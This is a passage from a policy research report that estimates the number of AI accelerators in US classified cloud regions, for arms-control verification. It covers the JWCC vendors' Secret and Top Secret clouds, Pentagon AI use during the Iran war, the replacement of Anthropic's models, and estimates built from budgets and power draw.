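4. The region stores the update in its own library, and administrators install it from there, usually after another test.

A classified region needs its own copy of everything that a commercial server fetches from elsewhere, such as sign-in services, security certificates and accelerator drivers. Services can therefore reach a classified region months after they reach a public one.

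Customers' data and AI models can enter the same way. Isolation slows daily updates but does little to keep out a large model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which would fit on a drive the size of a paperback or cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

Moving anything out is harder, because someone has to confirm it contains nothing classified. This check applies to the error reports and usage figures a company normally collects from its servers. The company's ordinary dashboards may therefore show little about its classified machines, and someone with a clearance would have to compile the monthly JWCC usage figures separately.

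A provider must also give the Pentagon 30 days' notice of a significant change, meaning one likely to affect security, and an assessor examines the system afterwards. If a provider makes a risky change without approval, DISA can revoke its authorisation. A new type of accelerator might well count as a significant change, but a thousand more servers of an approved type might not, so these notices would be an unreliable record of growth in computing capacity.

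### The four companies' classified clouds

All four JWCC vendors sell computing for Secret and Top Secret work, but they package it differently. Some of the dates below are for openings and others are for authorisations, because the companies do not all publish the same milestones.

| Company | Offering | Key dates | Public location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Two Secret and two Top Secret regions | First Top Secret region 2014, first Secret region 2017, second Top Secret region 2021, second Secret region 2025 | "East" or "West" |
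| Microsoft | Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret | Secret authorised at IL6 in 2019, Top Secret generally available in 2021 | Within the United States |
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Authorised for Secret and Top Secret by 2025 | Depends on where the customer installs it |
| Oracle | Isolated regions for national security customers | Dates less well documented | Within the United States |

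The first classified region from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, served the intelligence agencies and is now called Top Secret-East. ITPro's *AWS launches its second Top Secret region* quotes the company describing it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Top Secret-West followed. The newest region, Secret-West, opened on October 22, 2025. According to AWS (2025), it has several availability zones and is authorised under both ICD 503 and IL6, so intelligence agencies and the Pentagon can both use it. It gives customers in the western United States faster responses and lets them keep a second copy of their systems far from the older Secret region. Amazon plans to expand its classified regions further.

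Microsoft has a broadly similar setup of separate Secret and Top Secret clouds, each spanning more than one region. Google's main classified product is equipment and software that can run in a customer's or partner's building without connecting to Google or the internet, and a customer can start with a few racks. There may be no named region for outsiders to track, and the number of sites depends on how many customers have installed the system. Oracle also builds regions that are cut off from the internet, and it has long marketed smaller regions than its rivals do.

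If all four companies met JWCC's minimum of three data centers per classification level on time, they have had at least 12 Secret and 12 Top Secret data centers between them since mid-2024. These may occupy fewer than 24 buildings, because a Secret hall and a Top Secret hall could share one.

DISA requires a cloud provider to give its customer agency a list of every place where the agency's data could be and to update the list when it adds a site. AWS tells the public only that Secret-West is in the western United States. Under DISA's rules, the sites should be in the United States or its territories unless they are on Pentagon premises or an official has approved an exception. Those premises can include bases abroad where an agreement with the host country leaves jurisdiction with the United States.

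### Whose computer is it?

A classified region can serve customers outside the military. AWS markets its Secret cloud to intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, civilian agencies and defense contractors. A count of "military" accelerators could be based on who owns the chips, who controls the building, who pays for the computing or what the computing is for. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 would count as military under some of these criteria but not others.

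**Defense contractors in Amazon's Secret cloud.** MeriTalk reported that Amazon launched AWS Secret Cloud for Industry on June 30, 2026, letting contractors run their own classified work in its Secret cloud. Contractors previously had to build and maintain secure computer rooms for most such work. The service was first offered in Secret-East, the older region. Its first customer was Northrop Grumman, which makes bombers and missiles, but federally funded research centers and university laboratories that do defense work can also use it. DISA has authorized the service at IL6, and each contractor needs DCSA approval and a private connection from its own secure facility.

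Amazon owns the infrastructure, and Northrop Grumman pays for what it uses. The Pentagon may eventually cover the cost through the price of a weapon, but the contractor's computing is not a JWCC order. It would probably appear in the monthly JWCC report only within Amazon's company-wide totals. Designing a missile nonetheless has a clearly military purpose. A count of all the chips in Secret-East would include this work and that of civilian agencies, while a count of the Pentagon's own use would exclude both.

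Amazon says the service uses the same classified infrastructure as the Pentagon. It isn't clear whether a contractor and an Army office can share one physical server. DISA's rules call for physical separation from customers outside the federal government, but they also permit contractors to use IL6 clouds, mainly when operating a Secret system for the Pentagon. With approval, a contractor may also use such a cloud for its general Secret defense work.

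**The nuclear weapons agency's cloud.** The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs and maintains US nuclear warheads, is part of the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. NNSA (2026) announced on June 30 that it had set up a cloud with Amazon for Secret information that includes Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear weapons information with its own access rules under the Atomic Energy Act. The agency says this is the first cloud approved to process such data across the whole organisation. It will connect laboratories, factories and other sites for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also host NNSA's first work for the Genesis Mission, a presidential program to speed up scientific research with AI.

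NNSA did not disclose where the hardware is, who owns it or whether it belongs to one of Amazon's existing Secret regions. If it does, a count of that region would already include it, but an enclave that Amazon built at a nuclear site would be additional and would not appear on any list of regions. Whether the hardware counts as military depends on the definition. A treaty limited to defense ministries would exclude it, even though the warheads go on the Navy's submarines and the Air Force's missiles and bombers. If a treaty covered all weapons work, it would include the hardware, and its parties might then have to decide how to treat Genesis Mission research on the same servers.

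CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to the largest AI developers, is not a JWCC vendor. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave would put its AI cloud in data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos, a large defense contractor, will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, which CoreWeave cannot easily do alone.

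Up to four parties could have a claim to one server here: CoreWeave, which supplies the platform; Leidos, which secures it; the owner of the building; and the agency that uses it. The planned customers include both the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, so some of the work will probably be military and some not. Constantin describes clearance, rather than the supply of chips, as the constraint, which fits the way the separations work. A company with plenty of accelerators but no approved rooms can rely on the approval of a partner that has them. As a result, a survey of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle would no longer cover all the commercial AI clouds built for classified work.

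**Vendor equipment in a government building.** Through its AWS AI Factories service, Amazon installs Nvidia and Trainium accelerators in a customer's own data center and runs them for that customer alone. The customer provides the space, power and network connection. Amazon compares the result to a private region and offers it for work classified up to Top Secret. These sites can be large. Amazon's plan for the Saudi AI company HUMAIN allows for up to 150,000 AI chips, three quarters as many as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025.

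If the customer is an Air Force base, the military test is easy to pass because the building, user and purpose are all military. Ownership is harder to establish, and it affects which authorization is needed. DISA assesses a cloud that a company owns and operates for a provisional authorization, even if it is on a base. Equipment that the government owns needs only an authority to operate, and if a single military service or agency owns it, that organization's own official can grant the authority. Two identical rows of servers in the same building could therefore have different authorization records. Amazon's inventory would also include the accelerators that the Air Force rented but not the ones it owned.

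**Portable data centers.** Also in June 2026, AWS chose Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, as its preferred national security provider for mobile data centers (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). These centers are meant to bring computing close to the front line, where a connection to a distant region may be slow or fail. JWCC's tactical edge devices serve the same purpose.

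DISA treats a shipping container of cloud equipment on a base as part of the installation, just like a permanent building. A container at the front clearly has a military user and purpose, whoever owns it. The vendor's reports on tactical edge devices should include the container if a unit rents it through JWCC, but would not if the unit buys it directly from Anduril.

One container adds little to a national total, but one with three eight-chip servers would hold 24 H100s, above the threshold of 16 in the strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. A truck could move the container between inspections, so inspectors would need to identify it or its chips individually instead of relying on a list of sites.

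## What the military runs on this hardware

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-documented AI system on the Pentagon's classified networks. It combines data ranging from the weather to troop locations, and commanders use it to plan strikes. US forces relied on it in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. In early May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used it in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*.

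Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar denied AI picks the targets. At 40 hours a week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, so he is claiming a thousandfold reduction in labor. Sankar's company sells the software, and he did not say how much of the reduction comes from AI models. Much of it could come from databases and maps, which run on general-purpose processors.

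The largest published usage figures come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified, general-purpose AI platform. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. They sent tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out multistep tasks. If "tens of millions" means 50 million, the average user sent fewer than 40 prompts, or about two a week.

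The number of agents is harder to interpret. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an official complained in September of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil at all. Perhaps the Pentagon counts any saved set of instructions as an agent, while the official meant a program that can work alone for hours, which uses far more computing. This activity may not use any accelerators in classified regions.

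### Inference, fine-tuning and training

All the uses described so far are inference. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of specialised examples, such as intelligence reports. It takes far less accelerator time than training one from scratch.

The difference in scale is easy to estimate. Language models handle text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, and inference takes about two. Suppose the Army fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of Secret reports:

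6 × 10¹¹ parameters × 10⁹ tokens = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

At 40% of their advertised speed, the Army's eight servers, with 64 H100s in total, would take about six and a half hours to perform roughly 6 × 10²⁰ training operations. At the same efficiency, all of xAI's Colossus as of March 2025 would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, roughly a million times as many. The Army's servers would need more than 750 years to do that much training.

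Some evidence suggests that models are being fine-tuned for the military. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned" but does not say who tuned them, where, or on what data. A company could tune a model on its commercial servers using unclassified examples, but tuning on Secret documents would have to happen on a Secret system. In JWCC's draft work statement, the Defense Department asked vendors for tools to train models at every classification level. Some fine-tuning in classified regions therefore seems likely, though its scale is unknown.

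The Pentagon's announcements and the press coverage of Maven describe companies deploying finished models on classified networks. They contain no evidence of a frontier-scale training run in a classified region, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since the government could classify such a run.

There are better reasons to doubt that the Pentagon trains its own models on this hardware. It would need tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators in approved rooms, with hundreds of megawatts of power and cleared staff to run them. A company can instead train a model in a commercial data center and carry it into the region on a drive. The Pentagon also wants to be able to switch models quickly, so it has little reason to spend months training its own. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe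 every week".

### The agreements with eight companies

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon on its classified networks. It added Oracle later the same day. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. Reflection is a start-up that develops open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7". DISA's guide has no Level 7, and Breaking Defense (2026) called the term semi-official. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026) describes Level 7 as supporting "highly restricted data". Level 7 most likely means Top Secret networks.

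A company could have an agreement before its model was running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract and others were still settling the details. Stanley said his office was also working to clear "bureaucratic roadblocks", including the approvals a system needs before it can operate or connect to a network.

The Pentagon said all eight companies would "provide resources" for both levels, which could mean chips, engineers or software. It did not say how many accelerators they would supply or where. SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia and Reflection are not JWCC vendors, so their models probably run largely in the JWCC vendors' classified regions or in a partner's classified enclave.

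An inspector therefore could not assign accelerators to each of the eight and count them, because the same server might run an OpenAI model in the morning and Nvidia's Nemotron in the afternoon. Nemotron is open-weight, so the Pentagon could run it without Nvidia knowing how much it was used. The cloud operator would have better records of the hardware than the model's developer would.

### The removal of Anthropic's models

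Before these agreements, the Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic's model Claude. It used Claude on classified and unclassified networks, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Mathews (2026) reported that the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. Palantir and Anthropic had announced in November 2024 that Claude would run in Palantir's Secret-level environment on Amazon's cloud, so at least some of the work ran on a hyperscaler's hardware.

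Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American.

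The war with Iran began the next day, while the military was still using Claude. On March 17, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). If the 38 days that Stanley later cited began with the first strikes, they ended in early April, before that transition could have started. Claude therefore probably did most of the language-model work in Maven then. Michael later said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

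By September 10, Michael said the transition was about 90% complete. He said that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, which was after the six-month phase-out ended in late August. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling removed one possible reason to stop the transition.

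The Pentagon probably did finish replacing Anthropic's AI. On October 11, Sankar said in a CBS interview that it had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with open-weight models such as Nemotron. But Sankar works for Palantir, a contractor, and may have been thinking mainly of its own systems, which had switched long before. His statement is weaker evidence about the last 10% of classified work, some of which may not have involved Palantir.

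The switch provides little evidence about the number of accelerators. Operators can load a new model onto the chips that ran the old one if the new model's software supports them. They may need extra capacity during the changeover to run both models and compare the results. Afterwards, the same number of chips may handle more or less work than before. Michael said Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than Claude or ChatGPT, which could mean that Grok needs less computing per answer, or that it had more chips or fewer users.

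### The 894 million tokens a day

Stanley gave one figure that allows an estimate of the computing behind this work. During the Iran war, he said, the Pentagon saw 894 million tokens a day in "agentic workflows", or work done by AI agents. Spread evenly over a day, that is:

894,000,000 tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 10,350 tokens per second

The number of accelerators depends on how many tokens each can produce. Stanley did not name the hardware, so this estimate assumes an H100, which has an advertised speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so one H100 could produce at most 5,000 tokens per second. Generating text is usually much slower because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Assuming it reaches 2% to 20% of the maximum, one H100 would produce 100 to 1,000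 tokens per second.

| Tokens per second from each accelerator | Accelerators needed for 10,350 tokens per second | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 10 | 2 |
| 100 | About 100 | 13 |

A busy service that handles many requests together would be near the top row, and a lightly used one would be near the bottom. Newer chips or smaller models would lower both figures. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 100 accelerators would use only 1% of the power of a 10-megawatt site.

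This is the average computing power needed to produce a certain amount of text. The military may have needed much more, because staff planning an urgent strike cannot wait for demand to fall. If the busiest period had five times the average load, the range would rise to about 50 to 500 accelerators.

Processing input could require more accelerators, because an agent may read long reports before writing a short answer and may reread them at each step. Stanley did not say whether his figure of 894 million tokens included those the agents read. A chip can read faster than it writes because it can process many input tokens at once. If the figure excluded input and the agents read ten tokens for each one they wrote, reading at 2,000 tokens per second per chip would take about 50 more accelerators on average. If the figure included input, the original estimate is probably too high.

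The figure covers agentic workflows, so it may also exclude ordinary chat, and it almost certainly excludes models that find vehicles or buildings in images without producing text. It would also exclude fine-tuning. Stanley did not say which networks he was counting, so some of the tokens may have come from unclassified systems.

### Why the Pentagon can still be short of computing

In the same talk, Stanley called computing power "a bottleneck" and said his only sleepless nights came from the fear of running out. Computing power can be a bottleneck even if a dozen servers could handle the average load he described, partly because the Pentagon needs capacity in particular places and cannot run a classified service at full load all day.

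Each classified network needs its own copy of a model, however few people use it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 of them, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. (Such a model may use only 100 billion of its parameters for any one token, but it has to keep the rest in memory.)

If the Pentagon ran four such models on both its Secret and Top Secret networks, the eight copies would occupy 128 H100s before anyone asked a question. A backup set in a second region would double that to 256. The real models may be smaller or larger, as companies often don't disclose their sizes. But offering several models at each level requires more accelerators than would be estimated from the token count alone.

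A Top Secret workload cannot move to idle accelerators in an unclassified region. The Pentagon might borrow commercial capacity for some work, but it could not send Secret reports there.

Stanley also said "my biggest fear is, can we keep up" with demand from military users, and the Pentagon was looking for more capacity at every classification level. Agents can increase demand quickly because one person can start many of them. If 1.3 million people, as many as used GenAI.mil in its first five months, had agents that produced 100,000 tokens a day per person, the total would be 130 billion tokens a day, about 145 times Stanley's wartime figure. By the same method as before, that would take roughly 1,500 to 15,000 accelerators on average, and more at peak times.

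Stanley may also have meant more than accelerators by "compute". He reported that network use had risen fourfold during the war. Ordinary processors, storage and network links have to grow along with the AI models, because an agent that searches a database a hundred times also adds to the database's load.

A shortage of money can limit computing even when chips are available. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, argues that commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance funds, which also pay for training, repairs and flight hours. The Iran war had drained those accounts by May, when the Pentagon estimated that the war had cost $29 billion so far. In June, the White House asked Congress for $67.1 billion in extra defense funds, with none dedicated to AI software. Lackey acknowledges a commercial interest in the argument because his company,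 Onebrief, sells such software.

He is writing about software rather than chips, but a command that rents accelerators by the hour probably has the same problem. If commands cannot promise to pay for more, vendors have less reason to risk installing accelerators for classified work before the next surge in demand.

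## How many AI accelerators are in classified regions

Neither the US government nor the four JWCC vendors appear to have published the number of AI accelerators in classified regions. DISA should have a rough idea, since each vendor must send it a monthly count of processor cores. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes tens of billions of dollars for AI hardware, but the column for quantities is blank. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) describes what the Pentagon has been paying for only as "scattered clusters" of GPUs.

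Company plans, electrical power and military spending each allow a rough estimate, but of different kinds of capacity. Installed capacity is hardware running in a classified region. Ordered capacity is computing that a customer has contracted to buy, even if the customer hasn't used it yet. Announced capacity exists only as a plan. Public numbers are best for announced capacity and worst for installed capacity.

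### Amazon and Nvidia's plan for 100,000 GPUs

On August 26, 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced that they would build "AI factories" for the US government, including 100,000 Nvidia GPUs on Amazon's secure infrastructure. Amazon says these are for federal and national security work at Impact Level 6 "and above". Level 6 covers Secret data and is the highest Impact Level, so "above" presumably means Top Secret.

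The companies gave no delivery date for the 100,000 GPUs. In the same announcement, Amazon said it would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs to its infrastructure worldwide in 2027 and 2028. This is in addition to its plan from earlier in the year to add more than 1 million, starting in 2026.

The government's GPUs are probably part of the 2 million. Amazon says the 2 million will go to its global infrastructure "including AI factories", the same term it uses for the government project. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) also describes the government project as part of the larger expansion. However, Amazon builds AI factories for other customers too, such as HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, so the term may not refer to the government project here. If the government's GPUs are part of the 2 million, they should arrive in 2027 and 2028. Any that come from the earlier batch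 of 1 million could arrive sooner.

The 2 million GPUs will be Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra models, according to Edwards. In 16-bit calculations, a Blackwell Ultra is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and a Rubin about four times as fast. If the government gets the same models, 100,000 GPUs would have the computing power of roughly 250,000 to 400,000 H100s, and more if many are Rubin Ultras. Even the low figure exceeds that of xAI's Colossus in March 2025, though Amazon may divide the government's chips among several sites and at least two classification levels.

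Some of these GPUs may be outside classified regions, because Amazon's AI factories can be installed in a customer's own building. Some may also not do military work, because "federal and national security" customers could include the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA. The announcement doesn't break down the 100,000 by agency, by site or between Secret and Top Secret.

Microsoft, Google and Oracle don't appear to have published comparable figures. Oracle is a partner in Solstice, a planned supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, but that machine is for public science. The classified cloud from CoreWeave and Leidos that Constantin described would add an unknown number of chips to those of the four JWCC vendors. If Amazon carries out its plan, US companies will install at least 100,000 GPUs for classified work over the next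 few years.

### What 1.3 gigawatts could hold

In November 2025, Amazon announced a larger but less specific plan to spend up to $50 billion adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. The new data centers would serve its Top Secret and Secret regions as well as GovCloud, its separate cloud for unclassified government work.

At a rule-of-thumb one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, 1.3 gigawatts could power 1.3 million of them. But Amazon will presumably install newer chips, which each use more power and do more computation. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU. Rubin racks draw more, and a reasonable guess is 3 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling.

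| Chip | Assumed power per chip | Chips in 1.3 gigawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, at Colossus's rate | 1.5 kW | About 870,000 | About 870,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2 kW | About 650,000 | About 1.6 million |
| Rubin | 3 kW | About 430,000 | About 1.7 million |

Current chips could provide about 1.7 million H100-equivalents on the same power, with far fewer physical chips, so 1.3 million is not an upper limit. Amazon also plans to offer its own Trainium chips in these regions. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, so a site full of them would have more chips but probably less computing power than one full of Rubins.

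These totals assume that every watt goes to accelerators and the equipment that supports them. Amazon's plan covers "AI and supercomputing", and some supercomputing, such as certain weather and physics simulations, runs on ordinary processors. It also isn't clear whether the 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling.

The budget suggests that Amazon intends to buy a lot of chips. Fifty billion dollars for 1.3 gigawatts is about $38 billion per gigawatt. The building, power equipment and cooling for a large data center cost about $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, so most of the money would be left for servers and networks. But "up to $50 billion" is a maximum, and Amazon can spend less if demand is low.

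Amazon hasn't said how much of the capacity will be classified. Suppose it divides the power the way the Pentagon divides its JWCC orders, about 40% of which were for Secret and Top Secret work. The classified share would then be 520 megawatts, enough for 650,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in Blackwell Ultra or Rubin chips. The real share could be very different. It could be lower because the more than 11,000 government agencies that Amazon says use its cloud must include many state and local bodies with no classified work. It could be higher because those agencies can already use AI in Amazon's commercial regions, so the shortage Amazon wants to fix may be worst at the classified levels.

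The two Amazon plans probably overlap. At 2 to 3 kilowatts each, 100,000 GPUs would need 200 to 300 megawatts, or about 15% to 23% of the 1.3 gigawatts. These GPUs may be the first large batch of chips for the new buildings, so adding the two figures could count the same hardware twice.

Amazon said it would break ground in 2026 but named no sites and gave no completion date, so outsiders cannot easily use building permits to track construction. Large data centers usually take more than a year to build, and halls for classified data then need approval before use. Little of the 1.3 gigawatts is therefore likely to be running in December 2026.

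The power method doesn't work for existing regions. The companies don't publish how much electricity their classified regions use, and a classified hall may share its building's power supply with commercial servers.

### How many GPUs the Pentagon's orders could rent

JWCC orders give a rough limit on the classified computing that the Pentagon has rented. If the 40% share for Secret and Top Secret work still holds for the latest total of $3.9 billion, and the orders cover about three years, then:

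$3.9 billion × 0.40 ÷ 3 years = $520 million a year

If the entire $520 million were spent on renting accelerators, which is unrealistic, it would rent about 20,000 GPUs for a year. This assumes a price of $3 an hour, or $26,280 per GPU over the year's 8,760 hours.

The $3 is only an illustration. The Pentagon's own prices aren't public, and rental prices in general vary with the chip, the supplier and the length of the commitment. The table shows how much the answer depends on the price. (The $6.25 row matches the invented $50 an hour for an eight-chip server in the earlier example of an Army order.)

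| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of one GPU for a year | GPUs that $520 million would rent |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $17,520 | About 30,000 |
| $3 | $26,280 | About 20,000 |
| $6.25 | $54,750 | About 9,500 |
| $10 | $87,600 | About 5,900 |

The true number is probably well below 20,000, because only part of the money pays for accelerators. If a tenth to a quarter of it does, the Pentagon rents the equivalent of about 2,000 to 5,000 GPUs running all year at $3 an hour each.

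Several other things would lower the estimate. The $3.9 billion includes money that customers may never spend or will spend only in later years. Classified computing may also cost more than commercial computing, since the vendor has to pay for approved rooms and cleared staff and has fewer customers to spread those costs over. If renting a GPU cost $6 an hour instead of $3, $520 million would rent half as many.

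Other considerations raise the estimate. The breakdown of JWCC orders leaves 10% of the money unexplained. If all of that was classified too, the annual figure would be $650 million, enough for about 25,000 GPUs at $3 an hour. The three-year average also understates recent orders. The Pentagon placed about $1.7 billion in orders between August 2024 and the 2025 count. If 40% of that was classified, it would come to $680 million, enough for about 26,000 GPUs for a year. Even together, these changes leave the limit in the tens of thousands of GPUs.

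Spending outside JWCC could change the estimate more. The JWCC totals leave out the intelligence agencies' C2E orders and defense contractors' use of Amazon's Secret cloud. They may also leave out some of the computing for AI that the Pentagon buys from software companies such as Palantir, which may pay for the computing themselves and include the cost in their prices.

Agencies may get some computing without paying for it. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported that Amazon had announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits, which customers use in place of money, for US intelligence agencies. If the agencies spent the full amount on GPUs at $3 an hour, they could run about 38,000 for a year, nearly twice as many as the Pentagon could rent with its classified JWCC orders. They will presumably use some of the credits for other services and may take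 several years to spend them, but an estimate based on payments would miss any GPUs they rent with credits.

Even a perfect record of spending would measure use rather than installed hardware. Vendors need spare chips for busy periods. If the Pentagon rented each GPU half the time on average, vendors would need to install 10,000 to supply the equivalent of 5,000 running all year. A vendor could also install thousands of chips in the hope of future orders.

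Amazon appears to expect demand to grow a great deal. Running 100,000 GPUs all year at $3 an hour would cost about $2.6 billion, which is five times the Pentagon's estimated classified orders under JWCC. It is also more than the average of $2.16 billion a year that the planned successor contract, JWCC UCM Core, would allow for all services from every vendor. Newer chips would probably cost more than $3 an hour. Amazon may be counting on the intelligence agencies, NNSA and defense contractors to use much of the capacity, or it may expect the Pentagon to find money elsewhere.

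### The Pentagon's request for its own AI data centers

The Pentagon has asked Congress for money on that scale, but mostly for its own data centers. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists a $46 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

| Budget line | Request | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary, procurement (the "AI Arsenal") | $29.5 billion | New data centers accredited as SCIFs, with their first GPUs and AI supercomputers |
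| DISA, operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion | Services and running costs |
| DISA, procurement | $4.2 billion | Equipment for government-owned AI systems |

Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that summarised the budget, describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, so it would not all buy hardware in one year. The budget tables list quantities of missiles and ships, but not of GPUs or data centers, for any of the three lines.

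At the $38 billion per gigawatt of Amazon's plan, the AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would pay for about 770 megawatts. That could power about 380,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs or 260,000 Rubins, either of which would equal about a million H100s. The real number would probably be lower, because the Pentagon wants hardened buildings that meet SCIF standards, and these cost more than ordinary data centers. It also buys fewer chips than Amazon, so it may pay more for each.

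Most of these chips would be in classified enclaves but not in a hyperscaler's classified region. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official called the AI Arsenal "government-owned AI infrastructure" and said it would support AI across the federal government as well as the military. But the Pentagon also plans to invest in some facilities that contractors own and operate, which Amazon or its rivals might run. It also wants regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, some next to military commands, and smaller systems in containers.

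The plan's "strategic training core" is the clearest public sign that the Pentagon wants hardware for training AI models as well as running them. The Pentagon may only want to fine-tune existing models, though, rather than train a frontier model from scratch.

Congress does not appear to have provided the money. All $46 billion is in the "mandatory" part of the request, which is separate from the annual spending bills. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says the administration assumed Congress would fund that part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills with a simple majority. Congress had no such bill to consider when Federal Budget IQ analysed DISA's request.

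The prospects then got worse. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that senators who write the annual spending bills doubted there would be another defense reconciliation bill. Lackey argued in July that the White House's emergency request for war funding was a more realistic route. But the closest item in that request was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details of what it would buy.

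In November the Pentagon was still working under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The resolution provides no money for the AI Arsenal, because its budget line had no 2026 funding to extend.

Even if Congress approved the $46 billion, the Pentagon would need time to spend it. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the government had committed only half of the money from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. Contractors would then have to build the data centers. The AI Arsenal therefore adds no chips to the number installed today, and it may never add any.

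A smaller DISA project is already under contract. In November 2025, the computer maker HPE (2025) announced a ten-year, $931 million agreement to modernise DISA's own data centers, partly to support AI services. If DISA spent the entire amount on GPUs at an assumed $50,000 each, including their servers, it could buy about 18,600 over the ten years, but it will surely spend much of the money on other equipment and services. Any GPUs it buys would add to the military total but would not be in a classified region run by a cloud company.

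### A rough estimate for today

Classified regions must have at least a few hundred accelerators at the end of 2026. Generating the tokens that the Pentagon used during the Iran war might have taken fewer than that on average, but keeping four very large models ready on both classified networks, with a backup set, would take 256 H100s. The minimum is probably higher, because several vendors run separate clouds at both classification levels and the intelligence agencies need AI too.

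A generous upper estimate has to include the intelligence agencies' spending, which is secret. If C2E cost $20 billion over its 15 years, which is near the low end of press estimates, spending would average $1.33 billion a year, some of it for unclassified services. Adding the Pentagon's $520 million brings the total to $1.85 billion a year. If all of that went to renting GPUs at $3 an hour, it would pay for about 70,000 running all year. If customers used the chips 80% of the time, the vendors would need about 88,000.

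Accelerators more plausibly account for a tenth to a quarter of the spending, which gives about 9,000 to 22,000 installed GPUs by the same calculation. Every input is uncertain, and the share for AI is a guess. A higher price per hour would lower the result, while credits, contractors' spending and hardware that vendors installed ahead of demand would raise it. The $3 price is meant for a chip like the H100, so the result is roughly in H100-equivalents. If the regions hold newer, more expensive chips, fewer of them could provide the same computing power.

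An estimate of around 10,000 accelerators also fits the Pentagon's complaints about shortages. That many chips could process far more text than Stanley's wartime figure, but they would be divided among vendors, classification levels and agencies that can't easily share capacity.

Satellite images are unlikely to narrow the range. If the four vendors divided 20,000 GPUs equally among the 24 Secret and Top Secret data centers that JWCC requires, each site would have about 830, drawing around 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably detect AI facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. An analyst might well see the building, since it also holds ordinary servers, but would have no good way to tell how much of its power went to AI.

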